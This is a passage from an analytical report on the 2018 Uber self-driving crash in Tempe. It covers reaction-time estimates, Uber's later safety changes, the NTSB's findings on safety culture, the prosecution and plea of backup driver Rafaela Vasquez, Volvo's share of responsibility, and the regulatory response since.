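Green objects to the whole approach. He argues that the police misjudged how far away Herzberg was visible and how quickly a driver would react, and that they used data on people who were driving, while Vasquez was supervising a car that drove itself. He considers the NTSB's treatment of automation complacency largely competent, but thinks it contradicts the agency's conclusion that Vasquez was the probable cause.

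His distinction matters even for a supervisor who never looks away. An ordinary driver who sees a pedestrian in the road knows the car will not slow down by itself, but a supervisor may wait to see whether it does. Waiting one second would have used more than a third of the 2.7 seconds available after the curve.

In the simulator study by Nkusi and colleagues, eight of the 22 participants took more than 4.3 seconds to respond, or did not respond in time. In Tempe, 4.3 seconds passed between the radar's first detection and the crash. The result suggests that inattentive supervisors may respond too late, but it does not predict whether one following Uber's instructions would have responded in time.

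A second employee in the car might have helped, but nobody has tested or simulated this. If that employee had shouted one second after the car left the curve, Vasquez would have heard it 2.9 seconds before impact, slightly earlier than City Safety's warning. She would still have had to look up, find Herzberg and brake. The second employee would have had to be watching the road at that moment instead of the laptop.

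### How certain each answer is

The strongest case is that an attentive driver would have prevented the death, because it rests on measured distances and leaves more than a second to spare under reasonable assumptions. This assumes a driver who is watching the road and ready to brake, so the case is weaker the more likely it is that someone supervising an automated car would behave differently.

The evidence is nearly as strong that a working City Safety would have greatly reduced the impact speed. Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's track test both support this, and the tests at lower speeds are consistent with it. The car would probably have missed Herzberg completely, but this is less certain because it depended on her continuing to walk. It is unknown how City Safety would have performed in Uber's car with the radar interference unsolved.

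It is much harder to argue that Uber's restrictions on its own software's emergency braking decided the outcome. Because the software recognized the danger so late, Uber would have had to remove several restrictions together to prevent the collision, and even then the car would have stopped with less than two metres to spare in ideal conditions. But letting the software brake at 0.71 g immediately, without the jerk limit, would probably have made the crash far less violent.

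## December 2018 to November 2019: Uber's changes and the NTSB's findings

Uber stopped all testing of its self-driving cars on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor had the state suspend Uber's testing there. The company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and then laid off Vasquez.

Uber ATG reviewed its own testing and commissioned an outside review. The NTSB's investigators told the company about safety problems as they found them, so Uber could act on some of them a year before the board published its conclusions.

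### A one-mile loop in Pittsburgh

Uber resumed self-driving tests on public roads on 20 December 2018. Billington (2018), a trade journalist, reported that Pennsylvania's transport department had authorized the tests, in which two Volvos would drive a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh without passengers. According to the Associated Press's *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018), the tests would run only in daylight on weekdays and not in bad weather.

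| | Tempe, March 2018 | Pittsburgh, from December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| City Safety while Uber's software drove | Off | Warning and braking both on |
| Software's first response to an emergency | One-second pause | No pause |
| Mitigation braking | No | Yes |
| Limit on jerk | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Employees in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on the driver's attention | Recorded video that managers seldom watched | Live gaze monitoring |
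| Driving time | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber now called both employees "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and the software and take over when necessary. The other used the tablet and also watched the road. An Uber spokesperson had said in 2018 that keeping the car safe was never the second employee's job, but the new rules made it one of their duties.

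If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video. New drivers also had to complete at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, which covered the limitations of City Safety and Uber's software.

Several of these changes, including the lower maximum speed, needed no new technology. A car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph.

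Changing the software's emergency response was more delicate, because Uber had introduced action suppression, the one-second pause, to deal with false alarms. According to the NTSB, Uber first shortened the pause and tested the effect, then removed the pause completely. Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased and that the cars were not braking hard for nonexistent hazards more often than before.

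This doesn't show that the pause had been unnecessary in Tempe, because the Pittsburgh tests were much easier. A car can stop in a much shorter distance within the software's limits if it is moving more slowly or has a higher jerk limit, so fewer hazards count as emergencies. The stopping distances below assume that Uber kept its 0.71 g cap on braking force, since the NTSB reports no change to it.

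| Jerk limit | Stopping distance from 45 mph | Stopping distance from 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s³ | 42 metres | 16 metres |
| 20 m/s³ | 32 metres | 11 metres |

In Tempe, a nonexistent obstacle up to 42 metres ahead could have set off an emergency if the car had no room to steer around it. In Pittsburgh, it would have had to appear within 11 metres, where the sensors have a much better view. So the new software could have had fewer false emergencies even if it was as prone to detecting nonexistent objects as the old software.

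### Were the two systems incompatible?

By December 2018, Uber and Volvo had resolved the two problems they had given as reasons for not running City Safety alongside Uber's software. Uber moved its radars to a frequency that did not interfere with Volvo's. The two companies agreed on which system's braking command would take priority if both systems issued one. The NTSB says the priority depends on the circumstances but does not publish the rules.

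The companies could therefore correct the incompatibility and keep both systems. It is less clear how easily they could have done so before the crash. The work took at most nine months, but it may have taken less, since Uber was making many other changes during that time.

The NTSB's technical report on the automation says that Uber had planned some of its changes before the crash, but does not identify them. If restoring City Safety was among them, Uber already considered the shutdown temporary and chose to keep testing in the meantime. If not, the company had apparently accepted driving without the system for as long as it used these cars. Either way, the fleet was driving through Tempe at up to 45 mph without a safeguard that Uber could have restored.

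The Pittsburgh loop tested the solution to radar interference better than the solution to conflicts over braking. Radars interfere because of their frequencies, so a solution that works at 25 mph should also work at 45. Deciding which system controls the brakes is probably harder at higher speeds. A car at 25 mph can stop in 11 metres and seldom needs to do anything else, while a faster one may be steering around an obstacle when City Safety brakes.

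The new arrangement shows that the two systems could work together, so they probably could have done so in Tempe with enough preparation.

### How the NTSB judged the missing layers

The NTSB's board met on 19 November 2019 to decide what had caused the crash. Its three members adopted all the findings without amendment, according to the law firm Eckert Seamans' summary, *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019).

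The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated, since its own training prepared drivers for jaywalkers. The board did not fault Uber simply because its software had misjudged a pedestrian. It expected a system under development to fail, and reasoned that the danger depended on what else could catch the failure.

The board also objected that Uber had switched off the warning and automatic braking in the Volvo's City Safety system "without replacing their full capabilities". It found that the limits on braking in Uber's software made it worse in some respects at avoiding collisions than the system it replaced.

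That wording implies that switching off City Safety would have been safer if Uber's own software had braked equally well. This is partly true, but Uber would still have lost City Safety's independent analysis of the road.

The board considered Uber's removal of the second employee "even more significant" because the company had already weakened the car's automatic protection. In the board's view, Uber made this loss worse by rarely checking whether the remaining employee was watching the road.

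These decisions matter more together than separately. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that City Safety, the driver and the second employee each miss one in ten of the software's dangerous mistakes, and that their failures are unrelated. All three together would miss one mistake in a thousand. Without City Safety, the two employees would miss one in a hundred, and the driver alone would miss one in ten. Removing the second employee probably did more harm than this example suggests, because a colleague in the next seat also helps keep the driver attentive.

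Uber was unusual in relying on one person. Other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two (Beene and Levin, 2019, *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*).

### What "inadequate safety culture" meant

The NTSB traced Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture". It defined safety culture as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect how an organization manages safety. It assessed Uber's using the four parts of a safety management system, a formal method for controlling risk that is common in aviation.

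| Part of the system | What it involves | What the NTSB found at Uber ATG |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Setting out methods and responsibilities | No safety plan, and rules that managers applied inconsistently |
| Risk management | Deciding what protection each risk requires | Too few independent layers of protection |
| Safety assurance | Checking that the protection works | Cameras in the cars, but little review of the video |
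| Safety promotion | Training staff and communicating the rules | Phone and disciplinary rules inside a general booklet, with no separate signature |

Uber ATG had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager. This created a conflict of interest, because the person responsible for keeping the tests running also had to decide when they were too dangerous to continue. A separate safety manager would not have been responsible for test mileage, so raising a concern would not have set back their own work.

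After the crash, Uber set up a safety department under a new head with long experience in the field. It moved operational safety and driver training into this department, away from the teams that developed and tested the cars. It also let any employee report a concern and ask for testing to stop. In 2018 Robbie Miller had needed to email seven executives and lawyers to raise his concerns, and Uber kept testing the cars.

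The board also cited Uber's drug-testing policy, which required tests before hiring, at random and after a crash. Vasquez never took one, even though her supervisor came to the scene that night and could have asked her to. This lapse is reasonable evidence that Uber did not enforce its own safety rules, but the NTSB found that impairment was not a factor in the crash.

The NTSB's use of "safety culture" could be criticized as a name for whatever went wrong. The term's definition is largely about values and attitudes, while most of the evidence concerned job titles, documents and procedures. Those are easier to check, but an organization can have a safety department that everybody ignores, and employees can care a great deal about safety without having such a department.

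At a staff meeting in late November 2018, Uber's leaders responded to employees who had asked whether reports of dysfunction at Uber ATG were true, according to Business Insider's *We have screwed up*. Eric Meyhofer, who ran the division, said an internal survey had given it 83% for trust and 83% for teamwork. A source told Business Insider that the 83% was actually the score for employees' view of the company's commitment to safety. Meyhofer also said his teenage children had wanted to visit the office over the Thanksgiving break, which he took as a sign of what the division had built.

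Even if the source was right, the score is consistent with the NTSB's findings. It came months after the crash, when Uber had already begun to change. Staff can also believe sincerely in safety even if nobody at their company is responsible for considering all the risks together. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, rejected the article's description of the division but told employees "we have screwed up" and said Uber was radically changing how it developed and tested its cars.

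The board thought Uber's changes were promising but unfinished, writing that they "begin" to address the deficiencies. Its only recommendation to Uber was to finish putting a safety management system in place. Uber had told investigators in May 2019 that this would take another four to five years.

### Why the driver came first

The probable cause and contributing factors, which the members approved by three votes to none, were as follows.

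| Part of the statement | What the NTSB named |
|---|---|
| Probable cause | The backup driver failed to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone visually distracted her throughout the trip |
| Contributing factors at Uber ATG, all resulting from its inadequate safety culture | Inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks; ineffective oversight of backup drivers; a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing their automation complacency |
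| Further contributing factors | Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired; insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department |

The statement mentions neither City Safety nor the limits on braking in Uber's software. Someone who read only this part of the report would not learn that Uber had switched off the car's working emergency braking system.

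The NTSB does not explain the order, but the wording of its findings suggests that it distinguished between what caused this crash and what made Uber's tests more dangerous in general. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and that Vasquez's distraction "led to" her failure to detect Herzberg in time. It also found that Uber's failure to counter automation complacency "contributed to the crash". By contrast, it concluded that Uber's decisions on City Safety and braking rules increased the risks of testing on public roads.

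The evidence gives some support for this distinction. Calculations based on the actual road and car showed that an attentive driver could have stopped. The evidence for City Safety came from a simulation and tests of standard Volvos, and the board wrote only that the system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. Uber had also explicitly given the job of emergency braking to the driver, so when she was inattentive, the protection the company was relying on failed.

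But Vasquez was a safeguard too, and her failure mattered only because Uber's software had already made a mistake. If failing to catch that mistake can be the probable cause, there is a fairly good case that switching off City Safety, which would probably have caught it, was a contributing factor. The clearest difference is that Vasquez had been told to watch the road and did not, while Uber had deliberately switched off City Safety. That distinction is closer to a judgment about blame, which the NTSB says it does not make.

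The statement does cover the decision to disable City Safety, but indirectly. In his written testimony to a Senate committee the day after the meeting, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt listed the signs of Uber's inadequate safety culture and gave the shutdown of Volvo's warning and braking as an example. Since the board attributed all three of Uber's contributing factors to that culture, the shutdown fits best under "inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks".

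At the meeting, Sumwalt emphasized the company's role more than the formal statement did. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports that he called the actions of the software and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem". Shepardson's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* (2019) reports that he also described the collision as "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organization that had not made safety its top priority. His remarks are compatible with the formal statement if "probable cause" means the failure closest to the crash, but many readers will take it to mean the most important failure.

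### What the board members added

Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman, agreed with the decision but filed a separate statement on 25 November. He objected to calling the crash an accident, because everything about it was predictable "except for the exact time and place".

Landsberg saw automation complacency in Uber's managers as well as in Vasquez. In his account, she stopped watching after many trips without disaster, and the managers removed the second employee because everything was going so well, then did not use their cameras to check whether drivers were obeying the phone rule.

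The report Landsberg was agreeing with does not really support this explanation. Uber gave investigators two reasons for the change, a larger fleet and a simpler tablet, and neither was that the software had become reliable enough to need less supervision. Landsberg could still be right that a long run without a serious crash made the change seem safe. Managers can wrongly conclude that a weak safeguard is good enough because they have seen no harm from it, just as a driver who looks away and finds the road still clear can wrongly conclude that looking away is safe.

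He also held Herzberg partly responsible for her own safety, while acknowledging that some people would consider this blaming the victim. He noted that nearly 75% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70% happen between intersections. Given these figures, a company testing cars at night on city streets, as Uber was, should have expected to meet a pedestrian in the dark between intersections and planned for one who was not being careful.

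Landsberg was blunter about City Safety than the report was. He wrote that, in hindsight, Volvo's system was better able to detect a pedestrian in the circumstances that night.

Jennifer Homendy, the third member, directed her strongest criticism at NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency. She called its voluntary guidance, titled "A Vision for Safety", "a vision for lax safety", according to The Nation Thailand's *U.S. oversight of self-driving cars falls short* (2019). NHTSA promised to review the board's recommendations. It added, correctly, that every vehicle on the road still needed a fully attentive operator, but Uber had been relying on an attentive operator in Tempe.

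"Uber is now working on a safety management system. Are you?" Sumwalt asked other developers, in remarks quoted in Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber’s Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing*. He told them they did not need to have a crash first.

### Uber's response

Uber did not contest the findings in its quoted statements from the day of the meeting. Nat Beuse, a former NHTSA official who headed safety at its self-driving division, said the company deeply regretted Herzberg's death and had given investigators complete access to information about its technology. The Nation Thailand reported that Uber also pointed to more rigorous track testing, better training and an independent safety review board.

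Sumwalt praised Uber's cooperation. He said that the company's chief executive "did not hang up on me" when they spoke, a reference to an earlier dispute with Tesla's Elon Musk. Uber's cooperation made the investigation easier and probably helped the company improve its tests sooner, but it is not evidence of how well the new safeguards worked.

Uber expanded its voluntary safety report to NHTSA in August 2020 and promised to publish more about the safety of its self-driving cars. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) described the expansion as Uber's first major attempt to answer the criticism since the NTSB's decision.

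## 2019 to 2023: who was held responsible

While Uber was rebuilding its test programme, Arizona prosecutors were deciding whether the company or its driver had committed a crime. Tempe is in Maricopa County, but that county's prosecutors had worked with Uber on a 2016 campaign against drunk driving, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County.

### No charges against Uber

In a short letter on 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" after a very thorough review of the evidence, but she gave no reasons (Polk, 2019).

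Polk did not decide whether to charge Vasquez. She thought the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that Tempe police have an expert determine what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when. She then sent the case back to Maricopa County. WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019) attributed the original transfer to a potential conflict of interest. That conflict concerned only Uber, so it ended when Polk cleared the company.

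Maricopa's prosecutors could pursue the driver only because another office had ruled out a case against her employer, Uber. If they had later suspected Uber as well, they would have had a conflict of interest again.

Polk also made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its final report, which included findings on Uber's lack of a safety plan and Volvo's simulation of City Safety. She may have seen some of this evidence in the police file. But Maricopa County had the full report before it charged Vasquez, and no prosecutor is known to have reconsidered charging Uber in light of it.

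A charge against Uber would have been difficult in any case. No safety standard required City Safety, the Volvo's emergency braking system, and Arizona had not asked for a safety plan. Different teams, each for its own reason, had made the decisions that left one person as the car's last working safeguard, so a prosecutor would have had to show that the decisions together amounted to a crime. The case against Vasquez was much simpler because a camera had recorded her looking down.

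Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum. Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, dated the settlement to 28 March 2018, ten days after the crash. They argued that Uber wanted to avoid a lawsuit that would have forced it to hand over internal documents. That motive is their inference, and a quick settlement also spares a grieving family years in court. The settlement meant that no civil court examined Uber's decisions in a case brought by Herzberg's family, who had the strongest claim.

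The lawyers said that Tempe and Arizona also had an interest in avoiding liability for the death, and they considered this a reason to distrust the investigation by Tempe's own police. The police had also relied on Uber's managers to explain the technology. They needed Uber's help to understand a novel system, but they could have asked its engineers as well.

### The charge and the defence

In August 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Arizona law defines this as causing a death through criminal negligence, a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A grand jury normally hears only the prosecution's evidence and decides whether it justifies a trial.

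Prosecutors argued that Vasquez had been watching "The Voice" on her phone and would easily have avoided Herzberg if she had been watching the road. Their main witness was Kasey Marsland, a Tempe detective. Most of what the public knows about his testimony comes from the 2021 motion in which Kratter and Morrison asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. The motion is advocacy, but it quotes the transcript. The jurors seem to have had doubts, since their questions took up half of the 50-page transcript, and the lawyers wrote that the vote to indict was very close.

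One of the lawyers' better points concerned reaction time. Marsland had done two versions of a calculation of what would have happened if a driver going 43.5 mph had first seen Herzberg from 143 feet away.

| Driver's reaction time | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | The car stops about 43 feet short of Herzberg |
| 1.25 seconds | The car reaches her path at about 12 mph |

Two newspapers reported incompatible results in 2018, evidently because one used the version with the faster reaction and the other used the version with the slower one.

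According to the motion, Marsland told the grand jury that he always used the upper end of the published range, 1.25 seconds, but the result he gave them was for 0.5 seconds. He had based the shorter time on watching Vasquez's eyes in the video. If the lawyers described this correctly, he made the crash sound easier to avoid than his own report did.

However, the slower version helps Vasquez less than her lawyers claimed. They wrote that the car would have hit Herzberg at 12 mph, but by the police's figures the delay would have given her just enough time to walk clear.

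The lawyers also argued that Marsland should have used the NTSB's sight distance of 243 feet, and that this would have led to "a completely different conclusion". That distance would have strengthened his conclusion, because a driver who took 1.25 seconds to react would have stopped with about 95 feet to spare.

#### City Safety and the empty seat

Marsland told the grand jury that City Safety could not coexist with Uber's software. The lawyers called this inaccurate. It was true of the car that night, but Uber had long been running both systems together by the time he testified. According to the motion, Volvo had also told him that City Safety would probably have prevented the collision, and he had not reviewed its data. He explained he was mostly concerned with "what we expect of most people", and most people did not have such technology.

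The switching off of City Safety did not give Vasquez a strong defence on causation. Under Arizona law, conduct causes a result if the result would not have happened without the conduct. If an attentive driver would have saved Herzberg, Vasquez's inattention meets that test even if City Safety would also have saved her.

It was a better defence on negligence, because how careless a driver is to look away depends partly on what the driver believes the car will do. Phoenix New Times reported the lawyers' claim that Uber had assured its drivers that the Volvo's braking was working alongside its own software. According to the motion, drivers once had to turn City Safety off by hand before leaving the garage, but after too many minor accidents on the way out, Uber changed the procedure and told them the system was always on.

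This is compatible with the NTSB's account. If drivers left the garage under manual control, City Safety was on for that part of the trip, and a driver could easily have thought the message applied to the rest of it. The motion does not reproduce the message, so it is hard to tell whether Uber misinformed its drivers or they misunderstood it.

The lawyers also said the grand jury never learned that Uber had designed the job for two people and had recently given it to one. When a juror asked about the tablet, Marsland said it swivelled to give access to a storage compartment. The lawyers said it swivelled so that the person in the passenger seat could use it. The absence of a second employee mattered to the charge because the law compares a defendant with a reasonable person "in the same situation", and Vasquez was supervising a self-driving car alone at night.

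#### Is a typical failure a gross one?

The NTSB had called Vasquez's long visual distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Her lawyers argued that typical behaviour cannot, by definition, be a gross deviation from reasonable care.

That goes too far, because the NTSB was describing how people tend to behave when they supervise automation, not how carefully they ought to behave. A court can find a speeding driver negligent even though plenty of drivers speed. But the argument does weaken a comparison between Vasquez and ordinary motorists. If most careful people would start looking away after 150 hours in her seat, the fact that she looked away shows less about her character than the same behaviour would in someone steering a car.

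The lawyers added that Uber had allowed its drivers to look away for up to five seconds at a time to do their tasks. That allowance would cover Vasquez's last glance, but not her longest ones or the total time she spent looking down.

The motion also describes a recorded 48-minute phone call from an Uber technical program manager, whom it does not name, to another Tempe detective. The manager said Uber had moved to one driver per car without an approved safety assessment, and that other drivers had fallen asleep at work. The manager had emailed superiors about inattentive drivers two years before the crash. The manager also said Uber had rejected the suggested remedies because of how they would look.

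The manager thought Vasquez bore some blame, but expected her to take a disproportionate share. These are one person's claims, as the defence summarized them. The manager offered supporting documents, but according to the lawyers the detective never asked for them. The grand jury did not hear about the call.

Prosecutors replied that they had no duty to give a grand jury every alternative theory that might help the defendant. They wrote, in a passage Kratter and Morrison quoted in 2022, that Vasquez could present her account at trial. This fairly describes what a grand jury is for, and the judge denied the motion. But the case never went to trial, so no jury weighed Vasquez's account against the prosecution's.

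### The plea

On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) described as a reduced charge. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses but did not set the amount.

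Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness means disregarding a known risk, whereas the original charge required only criminal negligence, which means failing to notice one. Vasquez therefore admitted to a more blameworthy state of mind, but she was no longer charged with causing Herzberg's death. People often accept plea bargains because trials are risky, so her plea is weak evidence of what she knew or which phone she was looking at.

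NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) quotes the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, as saying at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said Uber should share the blame. He said that with no second employee in the car, it was "not a question of if but when" a crash would happen.

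Brady's phrase describes the job after Uber redefined it following the crash. In March 2018, Vasquez also had to tag events and, according to her lawyers, follow work messages.

Garbarino gave no reasons for the sentence in the written order. Rachel Mitchell, the Maricopa County Attorney, called the sentence appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors, but did not list them. In a statement quoted in *Driver of Uber vehicle involved in death of woman in Tempe pleads guilty* (2023), she said that safety "must always be a driver's first priority", whatever technology a car has.

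Mitchell was treating Vasquez as an ordinary driver. That standard suits her less well than it suits a motorist using driver assistance, such as the Tesla owner whom California prosecutors charged with vehicular manslaughter in 2022 after a crash on Autopilot that killed two people. Vasquez was an employee testing a prototype her employer had designed, on a route and shift it had chosen.

The court recorded her offence as an "undesignated" felony. According to MLex (2023), it would become a misdemeanour only if she completed her sentence successfully. Her three-year sentence should have ended in July 2026, but no published order or news report appears to confirm that the court has discharged her or reclassified the offence.

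### A broken rule or a badly designed job?

Vasquez is the only person convicted over Herzberg's death. Whether that was fair depends on how much weight her own choices deserve relative to the working conditions Uber set.

The case against Vasquez rests on her choices and does not assume that people are good at watching machines. She accepted a job in which strangers' lives depended on her attention. Uber had trained her to expect jaywalkers, and she knew the rule against phones. Attention can drift involuntarily, but she put a phone where she could see it and looked towards it repeatedly for most of the trip. She could have stopped at any moment without special skill or anyone's permission. Other backup drivers did the same dull work under the same weak supervision, and most have no recorded phone violation.

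This argument is strongest if she was watching a programme on her personal phone, as the NTSB and the police concluded. If she was reading work messages that Uber required her to monitor, she was neglecting one of Uber's instructions in order to obey another, and much of the blame would shift to Uber.

On the opposing view, Uber created a job that people predictably fail at, removed the protections that would have caught the failure, and then let the operator take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator who may have had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and its makers.

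Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technology, made a related argument about Tempe in *Who Killed Elaine Herzberg?*, an essay that Kratter and Morrison quoted to the court. He wrote that the software misidentified Herzberg partly because of "a conscious choice about how safe the technology needed to be". He cited an Uber engineer who said the company had blamed a homeless woman and a Latina driver with a criminal record, even though its staff knew that the software for recognizing objects was broken.

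The engineer's remark supports Stilgoe if it is accurate, but a developer may legitimately test software it knows is faulty. Test cars have backup drivers because the software is faulty. The remark counts against Uber mainly because a company that knew its software was this weak needed stronger safeguards, and Uber had been removing safeguards.

Vasquez's defenders also have to explain how much control she had. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits best when the operator could not have changed the outcome, for example because the machine gave up control too late. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and, if she had been watching, probably enough time to use it. But she had little control over the conditions that made it hard to stay attentive, such as the length of the shift and the empty seat beside her. The idea therefore describes her position as an employee better than her position in the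 last six seconds before the crash.

Phoenix New Times reported both the critics' argument that Uber's policies had failed Vasquez and the NTSB's finding that she could probably have avoided the crash by paying attention. These are compatible, because Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road, and also if City Safety had been on and working. Showing that either Vasquez or Uber could have prevented the death therefore doesn't reduce the other's part in it.

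The disagreement is about culpability, which depends on what each party knew and what else it could have done. Vasquez knew that she was not watching the road, but she may not have known that City Safety was off or that Uber's software would not brake hard in an unavoidable collision. Uber knew both of these things and also knew that some of its drivers used their phones. It had months to act on this, far longer than the seconds Vasquez had. In Uber's favour, nobody there is known to have chosen the combination that left her as the last working safeguard.

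On this evidence, both the driver and Uber were at fault, and Uber's fault was probably greater because it had more information and more ways to prevent the death. Prosecutors charged only the driver, so her conviction is a poor guide to who was most responsible. That doesn't make the conviction wrong, since her guilt doesn't depend on whether Uber was punished, and probation was a fairly mild sentence for conduct that ended in a death.

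The two views also differ over whom it is useful to punish. Convicting a driver will lead some other drivers to keep their eyes on the road. But Uber's drivers already risked dismissal for using a phone, and managers who rarely checked still caught 18 of them in under a year. A harsher penalty does little if drivers don't expect to be caught, and it does not help someone whose attention fades involuntarily. A company can change the conditions for all of its drivers at once, as Uber did after the crash.

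Uber made those changes without facing a criminal charge. It had lost its Arizona operation, paid a settlement and had federal investigators examining its records, so pressure other than prosecution can change a company's behavior. Another developer might not learn the same lesson from Uber's experience, which shows that a fatal crash can close a test site, but also that prosecutors may charge the employee and not the company.

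### Volvo's share

Volvo faced no charge, and the NTSB did not name it in the probable cause or the contributing factors. Stilgoe wrote that Volvo had made clear that it took no part in the testing and had supplied the car but not the self-driving system. He thought Volvo's braking system would "almost certainly" have saved Herzberg if Uber's engineers had not switched it off. The tests suggest that it would probably have saved her, which is less certain than Stilgoe's claim but still supports Volvo's main defence that its system could have prevented her death.

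Stilgoe also quoted the president of Velodyne, which made the car's lidar, as saying that the lidar could have detected Herzberg clearly but "doesn't make the decision to put on the brakes". Both suppliers were right about their own products, but Uber had combined the parts, so it was mainly responsible for how they worked together.

Unlike Velodyne, Volvo had knowingly helped Uber switch off City Safety, and it understood better than anyone what the system could do for a pedestrian. Volvo could have made its help conditional on a fix for the radars and brakes, or on some replacement for the lost protection, before the cars went onto public roads. The later fix suggests this demand would have been realistic.

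The Uber manager who called the police said that Bosch, which made the steering system, had required Uber to write software that would sound an alert if the driver's hands left the wheel. According to the manager, Uber wrote the software but later removed it. If this is true, a supplier could demand a safeguard, but the demand achieved little unless the supplier checked that the safeguard stayed in place.

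Volvo therefore seems to bear some responsibility, but much less than Uber. It helped disable an independent safeguard and, as far as the published record shows, did not make sure that Uber had replaced it with anything adequate. But Volvo did not choose the routes, hire the drivers or remove the second employee, and it could reasonably expect a company testing self-driving cars to supervise them properly.

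## 2020 to 2026: rules for emergency braking and backup drivers

Neither the settlement nor the conviction changed what a company had to do before testing a self-driving car with one person aboard. The NTSB had tried to change those requirements with six recommendations in its final report. It cannot enforce them, so the organizations that received them could decide whether to act.

| Recipient | What the NTSB recommended | Latest record |
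|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an automated driving system on public roads | Declined in 2020; no closing date |
| NHTSA | Evaluate these reports, including how developers monitor backup drivers | Declined in 2020; no closing date |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers | No closing date |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | No closing date |
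| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the measures recommended to Arizona | Closed 15 December 2020 |
| Uber ATG | Finish putting a safety management system in place | Closed 26 April 2024 |

The closing dates come from the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, as it stood in August 2026. It does not give the reasons for closing. The NTSB can close a recommendation because the recipient carried it out, because the recipient refused, or because the recommendation no longer applied.

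The association, which represents state licensing officials, had the easiest task because it only had to inform and encourage the states, whether or not they changed their rules.

Uber's case is harder to interpret. The NTSB closed the recommendation at about the time the company had expected its safety management system to be ready. But Uber had agreed in December 2020 to sell the division, Uber ATG, to Aurora, a rival developer, which then concentrated on self-driving trucks. Uber ATG had stopped existing as a separate organization about three years before the NTSB closed the recommendation.

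### Why NHTSA said no

NHTSA rejected the NTSB's two recommendations in a letter of 6 March 2020. NHTSA (2020) wrote that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the reports for safety, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest approach. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to record this as an acceptable response.

The lack of agreed measures was a difficulty, and Sumwalt had conceded in his Senate testimony that it was hard to design a "vision test" for an automated driving system. But he argued that if no single test could show that a system was safe enough, a regulator had to assess the developer's safeguards as a whole.

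NHTSA's argument is a stronger argument against evaluating the reports than against requiring them. Regulators could also check much of what went wrong in Tempe without measuring how well the software drove. They could have used a short form to require Uber to report, in one place, whether the car's factory emergency braking stayed on, what replaced it if not, how many people were in the car, and how often managers watched the video of the driver.

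The NTSB complains that many of the voluntary reports contain little meaningful safety information. Compulsory reports might be no better unless someone at NHTSA read them critically, so the first recommendation would probably have achieved little without the second.

The NTSB cited the lessons of Tempe in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). In its later comments on automated trucks and buses, *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles*, it again called NHTSA's role in setting minimum safeguards critical.

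NHTSA came closest to the idea in January 2025, when it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which an independent assessor would have examined participating developers' work (Federal Register, 2025). NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) does not include the programme in its list of activities since April 2025.

### Before a test and after a crash

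No federal rule requires a developer to have a safety plan before testing on public roads. A company that adds its own sensors and software to an ordinary car, as Uber did, usually does not need NHTSA's permission either, though a state may require approval.

NHTSA reviews test vehicles that fail to meet a safety standard, for instance because they have no steering wheel. Between 2016 and 2025 it granted exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles, and in 2025 it made vehicles built in the United States eligible too. It can attach conditions to each exemption. A slow shuttle with no pedals may therefore need federal approval while a converted SUV doing 45 mph does not, even though the SUV can do far more harm to a pedestrian.

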